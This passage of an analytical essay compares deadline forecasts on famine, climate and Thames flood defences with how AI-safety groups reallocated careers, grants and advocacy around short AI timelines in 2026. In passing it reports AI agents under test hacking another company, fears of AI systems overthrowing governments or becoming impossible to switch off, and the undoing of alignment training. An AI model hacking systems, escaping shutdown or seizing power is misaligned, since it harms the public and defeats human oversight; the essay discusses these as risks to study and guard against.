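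The seed purchase also makes it easier to judge the proposal on the evidence available in 1967. The new wheat had already transformed Mexican harvests and done well in Indian trials. Nobody could be sure that it would succeed across India, but a government can decide on food aid one harvest at a time. Following the advice would have misallocated effort on a terrible scale, because the United States would have written off a country of 500 million people before anyone knew whether the wheat would succeed there, in return for grain that it could have redirected in any later year.

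The worst abuses connected with fears of overpopulation came later, and historians disagree about how far the forecasts contributed. In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency and suspended civil liberties. Her son Sanjay then led a sterilisation drive in which officials set quotas and withheld pay, housing or rations from people who refused. Doctors sterilised about eight million people in the year from April 1976.

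In *Fatal Misconception* (2008), the historian Matthew Connelly put much of the blame for India's coercive sterilisation drive on an international movement of donors and population experts, who had spent years urging India to meet targets and went on supporting it during the emergency. But India had had an official family-planning programme since 1952, and some of its own politicians and economists feared population growth. The drive also depended on Mrs Gandhi's emergency powers, which no foreigner had given her. The predictions of famine probably made foreign governments slower to object, but it would be hard to show that a date in an American book led an Indian official to set a quota. Voters removed Mrs Gandhi in 1977, and sterilisations fell below a million the next year, so the coercion also damaged the voluntary programme.

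### The bet on five metals

The forecasts in *Famine 1975!* and *The Population Bomb* carried no financial penalty for being wrong. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought that human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, offered to bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues accepted and made an imaginary purchase of $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay them any increase in the inflation-adjusted price of the $1,000 basket by September 1990, and they would pay him any decrease.

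The world's population grew by about 800 million in those ten years, and all five metals became cheaper. The basket was worth about $424 in 1980 dollars, so Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

The bet was a much better forecast than those in the books because it specified the quantities, the date and the source that would settle it, so neither side could dispute who had won. But it tested metal prices, which are only distantly related to famine. They depend on recessions, mining investment and cartels as well as on population, and the five prices were not independent tests. Economists later re-ran the bet for other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them, so Simon was partly lucky in his decade.

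Ehrlich didn't change his mind about population, and this evidence gave him little reason to. He might have learned more from bets on grain harvests or death rates in named countries, starting in 1968 and settled every year. The first few would have been settled while governments were still deciding about food aid.

### How a temperature became twelve years

Climate campaigners' dates trace back to a more respectable source, a 1992 treaty in which governments agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate without saying how much was dangerous. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes how this undefined limit became a date.

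From the mid-1990s, politicians and scientists increasingly treated 2°C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures as the limit. The Paris Agreement of 2015 added 1.5°C as a more ambitious goal. Scientists had meanwhile found that peak warming rises almost linearly with the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. Each temperature limit therefore has a carbon budget, the amount that people can still emit before warming reaches that limit.

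Dividing a carbon budget by annual emissions gives the time left before it is used up. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimated that the world could emit another 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, or 580 billion for an even chance. At 42 billion tonnes a year, the smaller budget would last 10 years and the larger about 14.

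The panel also used a more direct method. It extended the current rate of warming forward and concluded that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, which is 12 to 34 years after 2018. Newspapers reported that there were 12 years left to avoid catastrophe.

The headline gave only the early end of the range. It also presented 1.5°C as the point where catastrophe begins, although the damage from warming increases gradually and the panel had not described a sudden jump at 1.5°C. And it left out the condition that warming continued at the current rate, although lower emissions would slow warming and delay the date.

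The date also had a more useful meaning. In the panel's scenarios for staying close to 1.5°C, emissions fell by about 45% from their 2010 level by 2030. Someone who said "we have 12 years" might have meant that the world had 12 years to nearly halve its emissions, which was a fair summary of those scenarios. As with the "five years" of the 1940s, people could use the same number to mean different things.

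### What the critics feared, and what happened

Asayama and colleagues thought the deadline would do harm in several ways. First, governments would extend it instead of meeting it. A government can give itself a larger carbon budget by letting the temperature go above 1.5°C for a while and promising to bring it down later. More dangerously, it could reflect sunlight away from the Earth, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, which would hold the temperature down while carbon dioxide kept accumulating. Asayama and colleagues compared reflecting sunlight to overborrowing in the scarcity experiments, because people could make up for the borrowed time only by removing huge amounts of carbon from the air.

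By 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was saying that the world would inevitably exceed 1.5°C of warming, and urging governments to keep the excess small and brief. That is a reasonable response to the facts, but it means that a target which once implied a date for cutting emissions now depends partly on carbon removal that nobody has yet paid for.

They also feared that a countdown would make people judge policies by whether they met a numerical target, and neglect whether the policies were fair or would last. This fear is harder to check, because a policy can be unfair for many reasons.

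Another fear was that a climate emergency would be used to justify suspending democracy. In *The climate emergency*, Hayes (2021) cites the scientist James Lovelock, who called for doing so to fight emissions. In practice, emergency declarations have been much milder. The British parliament declared a climate emergency in May 2019, but the motion had no legal force, and later governments continued to use ordinary legislation.

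Asayama and colleagues' last main objection was that people would stop believing climate scientists when the date passed without a disaster. Dozens of earlier climate predictions had already expired, and Hayes adds a campaigner's 2008 warning that the world had 100 months left, a deadline that passed in 2016. Asayama's group also expected the alarm to appeal mainly to people who were already worried and to alienate others. Opposition to climate policy has grown. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, and Britain's Conservatives, who had put a net-zero target into law in 2019, promised in 2025 to repeal the act that contains it. But both complained mostly about cost, so it isn't clear that missed deadlines contributed much.

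Despite these harms, there is evidence that the deadline prompted people to act. Asayama and colleagues themselves credit the headlines with sparking the school strikes, Extinction Rebellion's civil disobedience and the proposal for a Green New Deal in the United States. Hayes, another critic, thinks emergency language is partly responsible for much of the recent political action, "or at least talk of" it.

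Greta Thunberg began her school strike in August 2018, two months before the IPCC report, and Extinction Rebellion's founders had also started organising before it. Headlines about the report therefore can't have started either movement, though they probably helped both to grow. More than a million pupils joined the strikes of March 2019.

The effect on laws is easier to trace, and it came more from the report than from the slogan. A week after the IPCC published the report, the British government asked its official climate advisers when the country should reach net zero emissions. They recommended 2050, and parliament made it law the following June. Extinction Rebellion had demanded 2025. Protesters may have made it easier for ministers to act quickly, but the date came from the advisers' assessment of what was feasible.

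Young activists in Germany took the government to court, and in 2021 the Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law let people use up so much of the national carbon budget by 2030 that later cuts would have to be drastic. Within weeks the government moved its target for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The budget was more useful than a deadline would have been, because the judges could use it to see how early delay would burden people in the 2030s.

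Campaigners who set precise targets have at least made it possible to check them. In 2017 Christiana Figueres, the former head of the UN climate secretariat, and six co-authors listed what the world had to achieve by 2020. When 2020 came, Legal Planet went through the list:

| Target for 2020 | Latest figure found in June 2020 |
|---|---|
| Global emissions falling | Falling, because of the pandemic |
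| Renewables supply 30% of electricity | 26.4% (2019) |
| Electric cars are 15% of new sales | 2.6% (2019) |
| $1 trillion a year for climate action | $546 billion (2018) |
| Green bonds worth over $810 billion a year | Perhaps $255 billion (2019) |

Jesse Reynolds, who scored the specific targets, concluded that the world had met none of them. He thought such deadlines harmful because supporters despair when they pass and opponents exploit them. Yet two of the targets were reached about three years late, in 2023, when renewables reached 30% of the world's electricity and electric cars passed 15% of new sales. Both count as failures under the original article's terms, but the delay is hardly a reason to give up.

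The article's central forecast has held up better than its targets. Figueres and her co-authors wrote that if emissions did not start falling by 2020, the Paris temperature goals would become almost unattainable. Emissions recovered after the pandemic and kept rising, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5°C warmer than pre-industrial times. The 1.5°C limit refers to a long-term average, so a single year above it doesn't breach it. But in November 2025 the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, estimated that the world could emit only another 170 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about four years of emissions at the current rate, and keep an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

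On that estimate the budget will run out around the end of 2029, so "12 years" was very nearly right as a forecast of when the world would use it up. It will probably look wrong in 2030 to anyone who took it as a forecast of catastrophe, because the world will be only slightly hotter than it was the year before. Campaigners who want to be believed in the 2030s would do well to start explaining now that using up the budget does not mean immediate catastrophe.

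### London's flood plan

The Environment Agency, which manages England's main flood defences, has to prepare for the same warming without knowing how fast the sea will rise. Its plan for London and the Thames Estuary, Thames Estuary 2100, includes many dates that the agency expects to change. According to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, officials check conditions in the estuary, including sea level, defences and population, every five years and revise the whole plan every ten.

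The agency has decided how high each wall must eventually be, so a change in the climate projections alters only the deadline for raising it. This makes the plan much less sensitive to a bad forecast than the Paddocks' list was, because an error in the date doesn't send money to the wrong place.

One of the main triggers is how often the agency closes the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river that keeps storm tides out of central London. Brand and Haigh explain in *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* that closures must average no more than 50 a year to leave engineers enough time for maintenance. If the walls upstream are higher, the agency can let bigger tides through and close the gates less often. So the date for raising those walls depends on when closures would otherwise pass the limit.

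Brand, who works for the agency, and Haigh, an oceanographer, built a model that simulates many possible futures for sea level, storms, tidal cycles and the accuracy of flood forecasts. In the model, closures passed the limit earlier than planners had assumed. In the revised plan of 2023, the agency brought the deadline for the upstream walls forward from 2065 to 2050.

It brought only some deadlines forward. The London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) notes that the sea was rising at about the rate the original plan had expected, so there was no reason to change the 2070 date for replacing the barrier. The deadline for raising the walls downstream stayed at 2040. A campaign that announces a single date can't easily distinguish work that needs to happen sooner from work that can stay on schedule.

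The agency also moved the deadline for choosing what will replace the barrier from 2050 to 2040. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* says this was to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. Until it chooses, the agency is keeping seven options open, and its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* says this requires securing the right to land for all of them. Keeping all seven open costs money, especially where so many people want to build.

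Unlike most campaigns, the plan has dealt with a danger that anyone can measure, since the sea rises by millimetres a year. Nobody could measure Stalin's progress towards a bomb or the chance of a nuclear accident. The agency also already has the authority to act, so what it needs is a schedule. The school strikers lacked that authority and had to attract attention, which would be hard to do with a figure such as an average of 50 closures a year.

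Even with good measurements, a trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to do the work. In August, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior agency officials had told ministers the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the gates are closing more often than expected. Closures could reach 50 a year by 2035, fifteen years before the new deadline for the upstream walls. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take up to 30 years to build.

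A choice in 2040 followed by 30 years of work would give London a new barrier in 2070, when the plan called for it. If London needs one by 2060, work has to start by 2030, and if it needs one by 2050, work should have started in 2020. Under the 2023 plan, the agency intended only to reassess its options by 2030.

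## How AI risk groups have acted on short timelines

When their forecasts change, people who work on AI risk usually have to reconsider which projects are still worth doing, whereas London's flood planners can simply change the date for raising a wall. A treaty or a doctorate that makes sense with twenty years left may be pointless with only one. Their own documents show which projects AI risk groups started and dropped as their forecasts changed.

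### Changes of plan before 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, was founded in 2000, under another name, to build a superhuman AI. In 2001 it guessed that its system would overtake human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, soon came to think that such a system would be dangerous by default, and MIRI spent most of the next two decades on mathematical research into making one safe. In January 2024 it announced that this research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that it would put policy and public communication first. Its argument was that AI was advancing faster than research on controlling it, which could be true whether superhuman AI was five years away or twenty.

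Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in September 2025. In a post of the same name a year later, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) wrote that a congressman had held up the book in Congress and that its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. MIRI also plans a march on Washington, which will go ahead only if 100,000 people sign up, according to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

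Simeon Campos, a French researcher, had given nearly the opposite advice. In December 2022 he sorted strategies for governing AI by whether human-level AI would arrive before or after 2030. If it came before, he recommended focusing on the few leading companies, because he saw a 70% chance that national policies would have no strong effect by then. He also advised against warning the general public about the danger, and worried that governments that noticed AI's potential might invest heavily in it. One commenter objected that risky plans look good only to people who treat a single date as certain. Campos agreed that large funders should hedge, but thought people in AI governance were too cautious if human-level AI came early.

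In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Companies and outside experts were to use the time to agree on shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading company paused.

By January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, thought human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2027, and he knew of no adequate plan for that. He asked people to write detailed plans that would work even if safety research made little progress.

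Later that year 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, shifted most of its effort to AI. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of its podcast, told listeners to expect about 80% of new episodes over the next two years to be about AI. In a discussion headed *Changes to the 80k podcast*, one listener asked for more guests who disagreed with most people in the movement, such as the AI researchers Yann LeCun and François Chollet. The request was reasonable, since listeners might change careers because of a forecast.

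### The call to spend 2027 on AI safety

In early November 2026, the research group METR reported that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, and several prominent forecasters moved their expected dates to 2027. By the end of the month, 80,000 Hours was asking people to change jobs.

Rodriguez appealed to people who think superintelligence may be only a year or two away. She used to answer "maybe" when they asked whether they should switch to AI safety, since many were already saving children's lives or sparing animals from torture. Now she asked them to make a plan that week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She asked people in other causes to stop their current work and said they could return to it if humanity survived. She argued that AI companies might pass a point of no return within 12–18 months, with models that were smarter than people and that nobody could switch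 off, though she acknowledged that there might be more time.

Her dates were earlier than most. Mother Jones reported that same month that even people who fear an AI takeover generally thought such extreme risks were a few years away rather than a few months.

Rodriguez relied on Claire Zabel of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, one of 80,000 Hours' biggest funders, to identify the most useful kinds of work. Zabel leads a team that plans for transformative AI arriving soon. Until 2024, she ran one that built up the field's capacity, which is slower work (Coefficient Giving, *Claire Zabel*). She now thinks most people should influence AI companies (as employees or outside critics), influence policy that can move very fast, or do safety research that can produce results quickly. In 2014, Ord recommended almost the reverse order, with recruiting first and specialist research last, but he thought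 there were 25 to 35 years to go.

Nikola Jurkovic, who has run workshops on planning for short timelines, narrowed the list further in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026). He wrote that most nontechnical people in AI safety were following plans unlikely to pay off within 6–12 months. He wanted them to press AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments, or to lobby California for a law or an executive order. For lobbying in Washington he set a trigger, like the limit on closures of the Thames Barrier. He recommended it if, within six months, there was an incident about ten times as severe as the one in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

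Jurkovic's own forecasts show how hard it is to plan slow work around a changing date. His earlier post, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, assumed a median of 2027. In February 2026 he moved it to the end of 2029, and in an edit that November, back to the end of 2027. Someone who followed his median and began a two-year degree in September 2026 would have expected to graduate about eighteen months before human-level AI arrived, but two months later would have expected to graduate about six months after it.

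### What a month's delay costs

Zabel supported her call for speed with a calculation, which Rodriguez relayed. Someone who has a year left and needs three months to learn the field and find a job has nine useful months. If they wait a month before starting, they lose one-ninth of that time, or 11%. With five years left, they have 57 useful months and lose only 1.8% by waiting a month.

But she loses one month of work whether the timeline is short or long. The percentage is higher on the short timeline because she had less total work to contribute. A month's delay does more harm with one year left only if a month of work achieves more on that timeline than on a longer one. This question of leverage is disputed.

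The time lost in switching jobs also matters more when timelines are short. Suppose she has to leave her present job for the three months and returns to it if she finds nothing. The last two columns show how much more valuable a month of AI safety work has to be than a month of her present work for the switch to be worth making.

| Time left | Useful months | Lost by waiting a month | If she is sure of a job | If her chance of a job is one in three |
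|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9 | 11% | 1.33 times | 2 times |
| 2 years | 21 | 4.8% | 1.14 times | 1.43 times |
| 5 years | 57 | 1.8% | 1.05 times | 1.16 times |

A nearer forecast date makes it more urgent to start, but it also makes switching careers harder to justify for someone who is unlikely to find a job. Rodriguez warned that applicants might hear nothing back, and her colleagues who advise people on switching said that many drop out once they see how much work it takes.

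The calculation also assumes that the extra month would be wasted. If she has a year left, spending one month choosing more carefully leaves her eight useful months instead of nine, so her choice has to be 12.5% better to make up for it. With five years left, it has to be only 1.8% better. Someone who gives the one-year case a 25% chance and the five-year case 75% can expect 45 useful months, and needs an improvement of about 2.3%. For her, a month of talking to people in several organisations is probably worth it. Rodriguez was speaking to people who believe they may get only a year, and her advice to hurry suits them much better than it suits the episode's other listeners.

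### Larger grants, approved faster

Coefficient Giving's spending has changed even more than the career advice. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also reported that it had made most of its grants of over $20 million for global catastrophic risks that year. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

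A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. When Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, wanted to start an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety, Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million twelve days after the first conversation. A two-month investigation would have used up a sixth of the remaining time if catastrophe were one year away, but only a thirtieth if it were five years away. Hasty approval does less harm when the grant is a first instalment, because the funder can reassess the project before paying more.

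Shorter timelines were one of two reasons Coefficient Giving gave for increasing its AI grants. It also expected a lot of new philanthropic money and wanted organisations to be ready for it. Organisations need time to hire and expand, so it thought money they received immediately was worth more than money they received two years later. This second reason applies to other causes too, and in the same year it increased its grants to global health and farm animal welfare. Shorter timelines therefore can't explain all of the growth in AI grants.

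The funder has also allowed for later dates. Zabel's team works alongside others that plan for a range of timelines, and some of the new grants cover multiple years. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, will get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three.

### Calls to slow AI down

If AI may escape human control within a year, research that takes three years can help only if someone slows AI development. That is why the people who shortened their forecasts in November also called for a pause or for "pacing", which means limiting how fast the most advanced systems improve.

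Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, reports in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026) that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking the US government to support international cooperation on the pace at which AI upgrades itself. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed to pace frontier AI development, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators inspect their work. Tang argues that such voluntary promises still need to be backed by international cooperation.

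After METR's report, the AI Futures Project called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency, reached a similar view. In three lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) said that AI systems might try to overthrow a government as early as the following year, and might succeed. He thought companies should probably slow down now so that they could stop later if they had to. He feared that, at present, a dangerous model might leak or be stolen even if the company held it back.

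Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano wanted the pause to last until security and alignment were good enough. The 2023 letter had asked for a pause of at least six months. A condition is a better basis for ending a pause than a fixed period, provided someone defines "good enough" before the companies want to resume.

The near date also limited what people asked of Congress. In the November elections, the Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, but overriding a presidential veto takes 290 and 67. Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, therefore began with measures that both parties might accept within two years, such as requiring companies to protect their models from theft before training more powerful ones. He thought whistleblower protection might also pass. None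 of these measures would stop a company from building superintelligence, though better security would make the slowdown Christiano wants less risky.

In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, 80,000 Hours also asked people who couldn't change jobs to tell friends, relatives and colleagues how worried they were, so that AI would become one of the country's top priorities. Campos had feared such publicity when he expected AI before 2030. Opinion had since changed a lot, and Wiblin reported that 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly.

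### What gained and what lost

| Kind of work | Change by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pressing AI companies to be more careful | Gained: first on the lists of both Zabel and Jurkovic |
| State laws and other fast policy | Gained |
| Public campaigning | Gained, at MIRI from 2024 and at 80,000 Hours in 2026 |
| Degrees and other slow training | Lost ground in advice aimed at short timelines |
| Outreach to students, support for junior politicians | Worth less if AI comes in 2027, according to Forethought |
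| Research that takes many years | Mixed: MIRI gave it lower priority, but Resolution received $160 million |
| Global health and animal welfare | Mixed: Rodriguez asked people to leave, but Coefficient Giving gave more |

The case against degrees is weaker than the November appeals may suggest. tlevin's example favoured the job over the master's only because of a guess about leverage. In *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, a student used different guesses and got the opposite answer. The student gave even odds to short and medium timelines, and assumed that rushing into technical research would achieve 5 units of good if timelines were short and 2 if they were medium, while staying in school would achieve 0 and 50. On those numbers, school has an expected value of 25 units and rushing has 3.5, and the chance of short timelines would have to exceed 90% to reverse the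 ranking. But the result depends on the estimate of 50, and the two options would tie if it were 7.

Young people lose the most if this advice is wrong, because most of their careers are still ahead of them. They can also contribute the least within a year. A lawyer with ten years' experience can help draft a state bill in January, while a second-year student who drops out will probably spend much of 2027 learning.

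Other causes have lost attention more clearly than money. All twelve posts that 80,000 Hours (2026) listed on its newsletter between September 24 and November 30 were about AI. But Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) invited people to start new funds for global health and wellbeing, with up to $50 million or more for each. Coefficient Giving described its higher giving in that area as a temporary surge, and had raised its 2026 allocation to programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion. If experienced staff leave global health for AI safety, global health charities may have fewer people who know how to use the extra money.

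### If 2027 turns out to be ordinary

Mowshowitz agreed that people should prepare for superintelligence in 2027, although he put the chance of AI being able to take over AI research that year at somewhat under 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting and treating 2027 as the expected date. He proposed judging a plan bad if it assumes there will be time beyond 2027, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback.

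Many of the jobs on Zabel's list pass both parts of the test. For example, someone who learns to test AI models in 2027 will still be useful in 2031. Spending all one's savings on a year of activism fails the second part, and so does telling legislators that disaster is certain by a particular month. Starting work on a treaty that would take fifteen years to achieve fails the first part unless other people are working on something faster.

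A person who leaves global health for a year can go back. Whether her old employer can also recover depends on what stopped when she left. For example, a vaccination programme that closes may take years to rebuild.

The test is less demanding than the portfolio Ord recommended, since it requires only a fallback. Wiblin interviewed Ord for the 80,000 Hours podcast earlier in 2026, and reported that Ord rejected blanket advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. Wiblin summarized the mistake as acting as though one's chosen date were certain. Rodriguez's November appeal comes close to the advice Ord rejected, although evidence since his interview gave her more reason for it.

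The argument over fallbacks has been fiercest among people who want a pause. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) described Plan A, in which the world agrees to stop, ideally for decades, and Plan C, a fallback if there is no such agreement. Under Plan C, the most careful companies stop at the last safe moment and use whatever lead they have over their rivals, a few months, to do alignment research with help from very advanced AI. Alexander wrote that until about 2023, most people in the field thought Plan A was hopeless and prepared for Plan C. He thought they were right to put more effort into Plan A after ChatGPT drew public attention to AI, but that they had now gone too far. Some wanted careful companies to stop immediately, even if no others did, and careful employees to quit, which would leave careless people to carry out Plan C.

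A hypothetical example shows what has to be true for Alexander to be right. Suppose the chance of a global pause is 10%, and humanity's chance of survival is 90% with a pause and 40% without one. The overall chance of survival is then 45%. Suppose also that if a careful company stops alone, the chance of survival without a pause falls to 30%. The company's example would then have to raise the chance of a global pause from 10% to 25% just to keep the overall chance of survival at 45%.

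In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz replied that people who help to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop. He thought that employees who quit and raised the alarm had obviously done good, and he denied that the field had agreed to work only on Plan A. He also said that the practical differences were smaller than they looked. Herd and cousin_it (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, after exchanging drafts on that question until neither wanted to change anything. They found that their positions had converged a good deal. They also noted that substantial money and effort were going to both approaches, which is some evidence against the fear that short timelines have driven everyone into one plan.

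### More money than organisations can use

In July 2026, before the forecasts moved, Anton Leicht worried in *The Flood* about a different kind of misallocation. Employees of AI companies were about to become very rich as their employers went public, and many would want to spend money on American AI policy. Only a handful of advocacy groups in Washington were ready to take it, and most of those used the same tactics. Leicht feared that donors would either give large sums to these few groups, which would provoke a backlash, or keep their money.

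Leicht's example was a draft bill from members of Congress Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have written the strongest state laws on advanced AI into federal law and funded the government's AI testing centre. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Leading safety groups rejected it, and one ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, who admitted that he liked the draft, thought it would probably have failed anyway. He worried more about how the groups' response would affect the next politician with an unusual proposal.

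Leicht explained that those groups believed they would get a better deal by waiting, because voters were growing more concerned. That belief is hard to reconcile with a forecast that 2027 may be decisive, because if it is, an adequate law in 2026 would be more useful than a good one in 2029. But short timelines don't clearly favour the bill, because it would have weakened the states' power to legislate, and Jurkovic is counting on California to act faster than the federal government.

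Coefficient Giving has tried to create more funding opportunities through *Project Tailwind* (2026), which invites people to found new AI safety organisations. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to Astral Codex Ten. Tsimerman's institute aims to hire 10–30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to reach 30–100 by September. If the decisive moment comes at the end of 2027, the last to join will have about three months, the time Zabel allows just for switching. They will have three years if it comes in 2030.

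Staff time also limits the funders. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, while a tiny number of advisers look for projects. If organisations could use $1 billion in 2026 and triple that amount every year, which would be extraordinarily fast, they could use $3 billion in 2027 and $9 billion in 2028. Most of the new money would therefore be spent too late if 2027 were the decisive year, whatever the donors believed about timelines.

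Small groups face the same limit. Mowshowitz's *Giving Tuesday* (2026) includes an appeal from Balsa Research, a charity he founded that campaigns against an old American shipping law. Balsa needed $250,000 to continue much as it was and could use about $650,000 over twelve months, but it didn't think it could realistically grow any faster. It also reported that about $60,000 given to academics had produced no meaningful results yet, whereas hiring one person in Washington had produced them sooner than expected. Mowshowitz is one of the people most worried about 2027, yet he still supports this work outside AI. He wrote that AI had to be his main focus, but that people also need hope that other things can improve.

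### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who doubt that superintelligence will remove every obstacle to change, launched the research organisation STABL in November 2026. STABL expects AI to transform society only as fast as people and institutions change. It favours using many defences at once, of which alignment is only one. It thinks the field has most neglected resilience, which means reducing the harm when other defences fail.

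They argue that anyone who can download a model can undo its alignment training, and that attempts to restrict powerful models have not stopped them from becoming widely available. So even if every leading company aligned its models perfectly, some people would still have dangerous ones. STABL therefore calls for monitoring and controlling AI systems on the assumption that some will misbehave, protecting likely targets such as power grids and water systems, and preparing for the attacks that get through.

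Much of this work, like strengthening school buildings in an earthquake zone, is useful whenever the disaster comes. It helps whether a person or an AI system is the cause, and it also suits people who don't believe in superintelligence. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal by two long-standing critics of predictions of environmental doom who say they have no expertise in AI, argues that new risks usually look much like old ones, and that the measures needed are more readily available and less sweeping than alarmed people suppose.

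Resilience offers less protection against Christiano's main fear, which is that AI systems will overthrow the government. A hospital that can run for a week without computers is well prepared for a cyberattack, but not for that. Some resilience work is also slow. A utility can fix known security holes in months, but the institutional reforms STABL has in mind may take many years. Evidence could settle part of the disagreement. STABL plans regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended research, and in the first ones expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If reviewers start accepting them, Narayanan and Kapoor will have less reason to expect slow change.

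A funder can pay for the work that can be done quickly without settling this dispute. Repairing a water company's software is a sensible precaution even if AI stalls in 2027, and it may stop an early attack if AI keeps advancing.

### What would count as misallocation

Ord suspects that some people in AI safety are betting on an early date. The best way to check would be to sort grants by when the work is expected to be useful and compare the result with the funders' own forecasts. If nine-tenths of the money went to projects that matter only before 2029, but the funders gave later dates a 50% chance, they would need a very strong argument that their money has more leverage if the date is early.

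Coefficient Giving's published totals by year and by field aren't enough to answer this. The lengths of the grants to Redwood and Epoch offer a hint, although a three-year grant may fund work that is mostly useful in the first year. The closest thing to an overview of the field is an earlier survey for the research group Rethink Priorities, in which Dickens reviewed 34 areas of work and 77 organisations. He found too little advocacy and communication aimed at getting governments and companies to adopt safety proposals. This suggests that the first people to move into such work were filling a gap, and that the call to join them in 2027 might eventually create a gap in other work.

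Jurkovic complained that most nontechnical people in AI safety were on plans that take longer than a year. If he was right, that would also suggest the field as a whole had not committed all its effort to a 2027 timeline when he wrote. But this was his impression, and he gave no count in his summary.

To judge whether the calls to switch careers did more good than harm, researchers would need to know what jobs people left, how long they took to find new work and whether they found any. Rodriguez's colleagues said that many people drop out, which suggests that this matters, but they gave no rate. A hundred people who each spend three months on failed applications lose a total of 25 years of work, which is a serious loss if most of them were good at their old jobs.

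Abandoned projects are harder to find, because people seldom announce that they have stopped. In October, 80,000 Hours advised staff at AI companies to leave immediately if events had made their projects obsolete and they could do more elsewhere. That may be good advice, since continuing useless work also misallocates effort. Outsiders could judge the advice better if people who stopped a project wrote down what they expected to happen, by when, and what would make them start again.

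80,000 Hours is well placed to collect some of this information because it runs an AI adviser that suggests jobs to people who want to switch and then helps keep them on track. At the end of 2027, it could ask everyone who used the adviser that winter what they had given up and what they had done instead.

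## How AI forecasts have been scored and revised

The appeals to change jobs in November 2026 came within weeks of a new forecast from the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*. The group has published its forecast dates since April 2025, along with its reasons for changing them. Outsiders can therefore see how the forecasts change with new evidence and ask whether the revisions help the people who rely on them.

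### Three milestones and five sets of dates

The group forecasts three milestones that are easy to confuse. The first is an automated coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The second, a superhuman AI researcher, is harder to build because it must be so good that the company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The third and hardest is AI that matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

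| Published | Milestone | Median or likely date | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI | Kokotajlo 2028; others late 2020s or early 2030s | First forecast |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029; Eli Lifland early 2032 | AI was speeding up research less than the group had thought |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028; Lifland mid-2030 | AI could complete longer tasks sooner than expected |
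| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo November 2027; Brendan Halstead January 2029; Lifland January 2030 | New methods, with similar results |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors: probably 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The last two rows are for different milestones, so the change between them was bigger than it looks. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at only 50%, and his colleagues expected it later than he did.

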